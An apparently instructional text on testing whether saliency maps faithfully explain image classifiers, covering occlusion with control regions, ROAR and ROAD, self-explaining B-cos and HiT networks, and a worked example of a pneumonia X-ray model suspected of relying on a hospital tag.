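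Several control regions are better than one. If removing each of 99 randomly placed regions of the same size and shape lowers the probability less than removing the highlighted region does, a result like this would occur by chance only about once in 100 times. The comparison should also use more than one fill, such as flat grey, a blurred copy and a patch of nearby background, because the choice of fill reversed the order of the backbones in the wafer study. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), based on breast MRI scans, reports that results also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct class.

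Removing part of an image can fail to reveal evidence the model uses if the model has a substitute for it. For example, if a classifier can recognize a fox by either its ears or its tail, hiding the ears may not change its prediction. Showing only the ears would reveal that they are sufficient.

Even a clear result shows only what the model does. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* points out that a better score on these tests does not show that the model relies on the intended evidence. If the model relies on a ball instead, a map that correctly marks the ball should still score well.

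### Altered images are unlike the training data

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square removes the evidence under it and also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in probability could come from either change. Binder and colleagues note that randomising a model's weights has a similar weakness, because it produces an implausible model.

Covering a control region helps separate the effect of the grey square itself from the effect of hiding the evidence. If the probability is 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.40 with the highlighted region covered and 0.75 with a control region covered, the grey square alone may account for 0.15 of the 0.50 drop, which leaves 0.35 for the hidden evidence. This assumes that a grey square is equally disruptive everywhere, which is doubtful if one lies in the middle of an animal and the other on plain sky.

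A more radical solution is to train a new classifier on altered images, so that they are normal for it. The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) does this by removing the highlighted pixels from the training images. If the maps mark the important pixels, the new classifier's accuracy should drop sharply as more of them are removed, according to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that the original study found several methods did little better than a random ranking.

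However, ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the maps. For the classifier that recognises foxes by a printed caption, a faithful map marks the caption, which ROAR then removes from every picture. The new classifier learns to recognise the animal instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map appears to have failed. ROAR therefore measures a property of the data, namely whether the highlighted pixels held information that the rest of the picture lacked.

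*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) also describes how masked inputs can carry information about the class, for instance through their shape. If a map follows the outline of a fox precisely, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a fox-shaped hole, and a new classifier could learn to recognise foxes from such holes.

Realistic infilling avoids retraining. ROAD, a successor to ROAR, fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the gap less conspicuous. Other methods use a generative model to fill it with plausible content based on the visible part of the image. This keeps the image close to the training data, but the filled region may contain the evidence that the test was meant to remove. For example, a generative model trained on captioned fox pictures might well restore a removed caption if the fox is still visible. The filled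 images therefore need to be checked before the result can be trusted.

None of these solutions is complete. If the highlighted region matters more than the control regions whether they are replaced with a flat fill, a blur or a realistic infill, the fill is unlikely to have caused the result. If the results differ between fills, the test is inconclusive.

### Models that produce their own maps

Another approach is to build a model that calculates its output from the map, so that nobody has to reconstruct the map afterwards. The pooled ending of a ResNet does this for the last grid of features but not for the pixels. Such an ending can reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did when Zhou and colleagues gave one to VGG.

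B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, extend the idea to the whole network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by its weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit, with weights scaled to length 1, also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output is large only if the input closely matches the weights, which encourages the network to learn weights that resemble the patterns it detects. For any given image, every layer then acts as a simple matrix, and multiplying all the matrices gives one matrix W(x) with

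class scores = W(x) · x

This product gives each pixel's contribution to a class score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly. Böhle and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of conventional networks, so the loss in accuracy can be small. The main practical drawback is that the model has to be designed and trained this way from the start, so the method cannot explain a conventional model already in use.

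Even an exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing a pixel, because W(x) depends on the image. Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 has the weights (1, 0) and receives the input (3, 4). The cosine between them is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The map attributes all of this output to the first value and none to the second, but changing the second value to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

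*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a related approach with HiT, a transformer that builds its class score from separate contributions by the image patches. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled its weights, as they should if the contributions come from what the network learned. However, keeping the patches separate limits how the network can combine information from different parts of the picture.

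### A classifier suspected of using a hospital tag

Suppose a convolutional network detects pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats more severe cases, and its X-rays have a small tag in the upper left corner. Grad-CAM often highlights that corner when the network predicts pneumonia. This pattern is only a reason to investigate. The table shows what the investigators could conclude from each result.

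| Test | Result | Permissible statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble all the weights | The corner stays bright | The method marks the tag even in an untrained network, so the map is no evidence of a shortcut |
| | The corner fades | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Make the map for "no pneumonia" | The corner is equally bright | The map does not show which answer the tag favours |
| | The corner is dark | The map links the tag to the pneumonia score |
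| Train a copy to rely on a similar planted tag | The map misses the tag | A dark corner in the original network's map would not clear it |
| | The map marks the tag | The method can reveal a tag of this size in this backbone |
| Cover the tag and matching control patches | Only the tag makes a clear difference | The network's output for these images depends on the tag |
| | Neither makes a difference | The network does not need the tag for these images |

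Suppose covering the tag lowers the average probability of pneumonia from 0.91 to 0.42, covering control patches never lowers it below 0.88, and the results are similar with a black patch, a blur and a patch of nearby background. The investigators can then conclude that the tag raised the network's probability substantially on these X-rays, but not that the network ignores the lungs, since something else could account for the remaining 0.42.

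Next, they could copy the tag onto X-rays from hospital B. If the average probability rises from 0.15 to 0.50, the tag also affects predictions for patients who were never at hospital A. If a meaningless symbol of the same size has the same effect, the network may be responding to any bright mark in that corner.

They could also keep the tag and blank out everything else. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) did something similar with photographs of skin lesions, on which doctors had often marked the biopsy site in ink. The share of photographs with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. When Pfau and colleagues blanked out everything except the ink, a DenseNet-121 still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the images. This suggests that the ink influenced the diagnoses, but many would also stay the same if the network gave every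 blanked image the same common diagnosis. The hospital investigators would therefore need to blank out the tag as well and compare the two results.

If covering the tag has no effect, the network might still recognise the hospital from other cues, such as the contrast of its scans. The investigators could check how well the network separates patients with and without pneumonia within each hospital. A network that only recognised the hospital would do no better than chance there, even if it did well on the combined data.

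The last step is to retrain the network on data in which the tag is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia. Pfau and colleagues did the equivalent by balancing their data so that 66% of the images for every diagnosis had ink. Their new model ranked diagnoses about as well as the old one (0.746 against 0.757, where 0.5 is chance). When only the ink was visible, it switched to the catch-all category "Other" for 79% of the images, which they considered a safer response. Its maps also varied less between diagnoses in how strongly they marked the ink, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The hospital investigators should therefore repeat the covering test on the retrained network rather than rely on its map looking better.
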